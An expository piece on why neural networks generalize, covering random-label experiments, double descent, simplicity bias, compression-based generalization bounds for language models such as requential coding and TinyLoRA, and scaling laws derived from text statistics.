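In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained standard image networks on them. The networks still learned the labels. One network, trained without added regularisation, classified about 86% of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels, but only about 10%, no better than guessing, after training on random ones. The architecture and number of parameters were the same in both cases, so a bound on the error on new photographs that depends only on these has to allow for the worse result.

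If a class of models can fit random labels, the Rademacher complexity bound on its error is vacuous, meaning that it limits the error only to a trivial value such as 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical complexity measures often give vacuous bounds for the weights of language models.

A second discovery was double descent. Belkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that as a model grows, its test error often peaks when it has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, then falls again. Textbooks had advised keeping models well below that size.

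Linear regression shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 noisy examples with p independent, normally distributed features, and the learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the examples as closely as possible. The noise in the labels then increases the test error by its variance times p/(99 − p) when p is less than 99, and by its variance times 100/(p − 101) when p is more than 101.

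| Features | Noise variance added to the test error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 times |
| 95 | 24 times |
| 105 | 25 times |
| 200 | 1.0 times |
| 1,000 | 0.1 times |

With about 100 features, very few settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and they need large weights to reproduce the noise. With 1,000 features, many settings fit, and the smallest one spreads the noise over many small weights whose effects mostly cancel out on new inputs. This spreading also weakens the signal. If all 1,000 features are equally likely to matter, the fitted weights capture on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weights. Extra features therefore help only if the way the learner chooses among perfect fits suits the problem.

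### Where the preference for simple functions comes from

One explanation for the success of large networks is that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, as in the earlier experiment with Boolean functions of seven inputs. If most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, almost any training method will find such a function.

A rival explanation is that gradient descent itself favors some solutions over others. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero converges to the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly, even though the loss does not reward small weights.

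Wilson's account relies on soft inductive bias but does not depend on where that bias comes from. The prior-weighted bound applies however the learner found its predictor, so a short description of the trained network is enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test error. Wilson also argues that double descent and the ability to fit noise are not unique to neural networks.

A preference for short descriptions leads to testable predictions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe a predictor and then the training labels given its predictions. Suppose a program sorts photographs into water birds and land birds. A rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per label, while a rule based on the bird's shape takes 1,000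 bits and needs 0.02 extra bits per label. The shape rule gives the smaller total only with more than 5,000 training photographs.

More data can also make a learner less reliable in new settings. With enough examples, it becomes worthwhile to describe complicated features that work only for the sources of the training data. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, each with a watermark from a set specific to its source. As the training data grew, the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

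### Guessing the weights at random

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. Guess and check favours some functions over others only because random weights produce them more often. If gradient descent generalises better, it must add a further preference.

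In their experiments, the learner had to reconstruct a 5 × 5 matrix from 15 weighted sums of its 25 entries. Infinitely many matrices agree with those sums. The true matrix had rank one, meaning all its rows were multiples of a single row, but the learner had no access to this fact. The test was to predict other weighted sums that don't follow from the first 15. The learner represented its answer as a product of weight matrices, in some cases with an activation function between them. The depth is the number of matrices, and the width is the size of the inner ones.

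Guess and check got worse as the width grew, until it did no better than a single random draw that ignored the data. Alexander and colleagues proved this for activation functions that satisfy σ(−z) = −σ(z), which include the linear function and tanh. Each entry of a wide product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries become almost independent and normally distributed. Knowing some weighted sums of independent entries then gives no information about unrelated sums, much as in the no-free-lunch argument.

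Greater depth had the opposite effect. Multiplying by a random matrix stretches some directions more than others. If each of ten multiplications stretched one direction twice as much as another, the first would end up 1,024 times as long as the second. A product of many random matrices is therefore usually close to rank one, which was the rank of the correct solution here. For linear networks with normalised weights and a rank-one target, Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth.

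Gradient descent did well at every width and depth tested with linear and tanh activations, though less well with a variant of max(0, z). In wide networks, it therefore adds a useful tendency that random weights lack. The result for depth is more limited, because products of many matrices tend towards low rank, which happened to match the target. Earlier experiments with ordinary networks had produced conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised about as well as gradient descent, but Peleg and Hein attributed this to flaws in the comparison and found guess and check inferior, especially in wide networks.

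Even where guess and check generalises well, it is far too slow for large problems. If random weights compute the right function with probability e^(−100), the prior-weighted bound requires about 2,060 examples for an error of 5%, but guess and check might need about 3 × 10^43 draws to find that function. Large networks therefore need gradient descent or something like it to search, whether or not it also adds a useful preference among functions that fit the data.

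How much of the initial preference survives depends on how the network is trained. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, starting from random weights at 25 different scales. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128, the network fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels at every scale, but its test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference.

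Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, reduced the range from about 26 percentage points to about 4. A standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, data augmentation and weight decay eliminated the range and reached 94.2%. These experiments varied only the scale of the initial weights, so they don't show whether training also erases preferences that come from the architecture.

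### Compressing a language model

To apply the prior-weighted bound, we need a short code for the trained model. The code can omit anything fixed in advance, such as the architecture and the random initial weights, but it must specify everything that training changed.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds of this kind for language models, the largest with over 800 million parameters. It kept the code short by letting training change the weights in only a small number of directions. However, the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out. The later paper counted tokens instead of documents as examples, so milder compression was enough, and it obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its guarantee covers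 the average loss when each next token is redrawn given the text that actually came before it, but does not directly cover entirely new documents.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a refined version that Finzi and others published in 2025:

test loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C.

Here V is the number of different tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. C is essentially the number of bits in the model's code, divided by the number of training tokens and multiplied by ln 2. The test loss is measured on a slightly smoothed model that never gives any token a probability close to zero.

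The next table applies this formula to models with 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It leaves out Σ, so the true penalties are somewhat larger.

| Bits per parameter in the code | Penalty added to the training loss |
|---|---|
| 16 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 |

A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of 10.8, so a penalty of 7.1 is too large to be of much use. A penalty of 0.64 means the model could give correct tokens about half as much probability on new text as on its training text.

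Rounding the weights can shorten the code to about 4 bits per parameter with little loss of quality. Shortening it much further requires describing how the model learned instead of listing its weights. An older method, prequential coding, stores the training text in compressed form, so that anyone can repeat the training. For 2 billion tokens at 5 bits each, that takes 10 billion bits, or 100 bits per parameter for a model with 100 million parameters. Most of those bits record details of the text that the model doesn't retain.

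Requential coding avoids storing the text. It uses two models, a teacher and a student:

- The teacher trains on real text in the usual way.
- At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce from a shared seed.
- A selection rule picks one candidate in such a way that the chosen batches have the same distribution as text generated by the teacher.
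- The student trains on that batch, and the code records only the candidate's position in the list.

Anyone with the recorded positions can recreate the student exactly, without the teacher or the real text. If the two models agree, the first candidate is good enough and its position takes almost no bits to record. In general, the number of bits needed is about the average of log₂(teacher's probability / student's probability) over text that the teacher generates.

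In tests on text and images with 100-million-parameter models, the code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude lower than with prequential coding. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code took about 1 bit per parameter. This figure fell as the models grew, so the bound became tighter. The bound was also better than the one for a hypothetical 4-bit rounding method that loses no accuracy. Larger models needed fewer total bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, the opposite of what their parameter counts would suggest.

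The bound also reflected memorisation. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, even though the training loss kept falling.

Producing the code would be impractical, because selecting a batch that takes K bits to encode requires about 2^K candidates, or about 10^30 for just 100 bits. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing it, which is sufficient because the bound requires only that a short code exists. The bound applies to the student, which approximates a normally trained model. It limits the student's average loss on text from the same source as the training data, but not the number of false statements it makes or its performance on other kinds of text.

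### Fine-tuning with a handful of parameters

The code can be much shorter if the model starts from pretrained weights, because the code then has to describe only the changes to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. LoRA-XS fixes the thin matrices using the main directions of the pretrained weights and trains a small r × r matrix between them. TinyLoRA writes each of these small matrices as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices and trains only the coefficients, which all parts of the network can share.

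*How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives the number of trainable parameters for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights:

| Method | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 81 million |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 32 | about 200,000 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA | as few as 1 |

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used TinyLoRA to train a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They adjusted 13 numbers of 16 bits each, 26 bytes in total. On harder mathematics tests, they achieved 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

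Thirteen such numbers have 2^208 possible settings. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and with that many examples the finite-class formula limits the gap between training and test accuracy to about 10 percentage points. The same formula required trillions of examples for the full set of weights. The calculation assumes that the pretraining data did not include the GSM8K problems, since otherwise the starting point would already depend on the examples.

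These results required reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. Training the model to imitate written solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, possibly because imitation also requires learning the solutions' wording, whereas the reward depends on whether the answer is right.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this kind of compression to obtain generalization guarantees for Qwen3.5-4B. They trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA, trained a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's predictions on text the student generated, and then rounded the student's parameters to five levels. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, while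 its weight changes took up about 15,000 times less space.

With 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy on new questions was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. In mathematics, with 456,285 training questions, the penalty for limited data was 7–8%, which corresponds to a description of a few thousand bits. The guarantee covers only questions from the same source as the training data, and nobody has shown that the method works for much larger models.

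The two-stage procedure separates the search from the final description. The teacher can search a large space because the bound depends only on the student's code. When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA student directly with reinforcement learning, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average.

Success with so few parameters is evidence of a low effective dimension. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always misses another line but usually hits a plane. Likewise, moving along 13 directions chosen without knowledge of the task is unlikely to reach a good setting of the weights unless good settings fill almost all the dimensions of the weight space. However, TinyLoRA's directions are not completely random, because they build on the main directions of the pretrained weights.

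The low dimension also applies only to the adaptation. Twenty-six bytes cannot store English and arithmetic, which the model had already learned from trillions of tokens. As with a kernel shared between tasks, other data had already supplied most of what was needed to learn the features.

A low effective dimension can make the search easier too. Trying all 2^208 settings of TinyLoRA's parameters is impossible, but *How Low Can You Go* searches them with Bayesian optimisation, which needs no gradients and uses the scores of earlier trials to choose the next one.

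Changing the prompt, the instructions given to a model, can adapt the model without changing any weights. A prompt of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10^250 possibilities. The finite-class formula requires about 29,000 training examples to keep accuracy on new examples within 10 percentage points of accuracy on the training examples. Most of these prompts are gibberish, though. With a prior that favours ordinary sentences, a good prompt might take 3 bits per token to encode instead of 17, and about 5,300 examples would be enough.

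### Predicting how loss falls with more text

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. Engineers usually find the exponent by fitting a curve to many training runs. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent for data from two properties of the text. They extended the reasoning behind the Random Hierarchy Model, in which a network can use a correlation only once the correlation stands out from sampling noise.

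One property is how much a longer context helps. Let H_n be the lowest possible average loss when predicting a token from the n tokens before it. As n grows, H_n approaches a floor H_∞:

H_n − H_∞ ≈ n^(−γ).

The other property is how quickly correlations between tokens fade with distance. For every pair of tokens, we can compare how often they occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value, which measures the strongest correlation, falls roughly as n^(−β).

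With P training tokens, the measured frequencies have random errors of order 1/√P. A correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so a model can make use of about P^(1/(2β)) preceding tokens. If it quickly learns to use those tokens well, its loss is close to the best possible for a context of that length, which gives

loss − H_∞ ≈ P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of text from each collection. The last column below gives 95% intervals for the power fitted to the first eight points of the GPT-2-style loss curves.

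| Text | γ | β | Predicted power | Fitted power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173–0.185 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147–0.161 |

For TinyStories, 3.4 times as much data doubles the usable context, which reduces the loss above the floor by about 20%. Halving that part of the loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText-103.

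The predictions agree well with the training runs, although including four more points for TinyStories lowers the fitted range to 0.149–0.175. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the usable context approaches the model's maximum context length. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will coincide after rescaling, and they largely do.

The prediction depends more on training than the formula suggests. Measuring γ by counting would run into the curse of dimensionality, since a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 10^39 contexts of ten tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated H_n from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the losses of different language models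 converge to the same values for contexts of up to 32 tokens.

The theory also assumes that models learn to use nearby tokens quickly. In the experiments, losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens did approach their floors faster than the overall loss fell. Kernels and shallow networks would probably not satisfy this assumption, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length.

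The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText-103, correlations follow a power law with a different exponent beyond about 32 tokens, so the scaling exponent might also change with more data.

In an older account, Sharma and Kaplan (2020), among others, derive scaling laws from the intrinsic dimension k of the data. If n examples lie on a k-dimensional surface, the distance between neighbours is of order n^(−1/k). Interpolating a smooth function between neighbours gives an error proportional to the square of that distance, so the squared error falls as n^(−4/k). When predictions are nearly optimal, a language model's loss above the floor behaves much like a squared error, so a power of 0.185 would correspond to about 22 dimensions and a power of 0.141 to about 28.

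This account applies to images as well as text, but it is hard to test because estimates of k are unreliable at such values. It is also unclear how to measure distance between texts, since adding the word "not" changes one token and reverses the meaning. Measuring distances between a network's internal representations avoids this problem, but the dimension then depends on what the network has learned as well as on the text.
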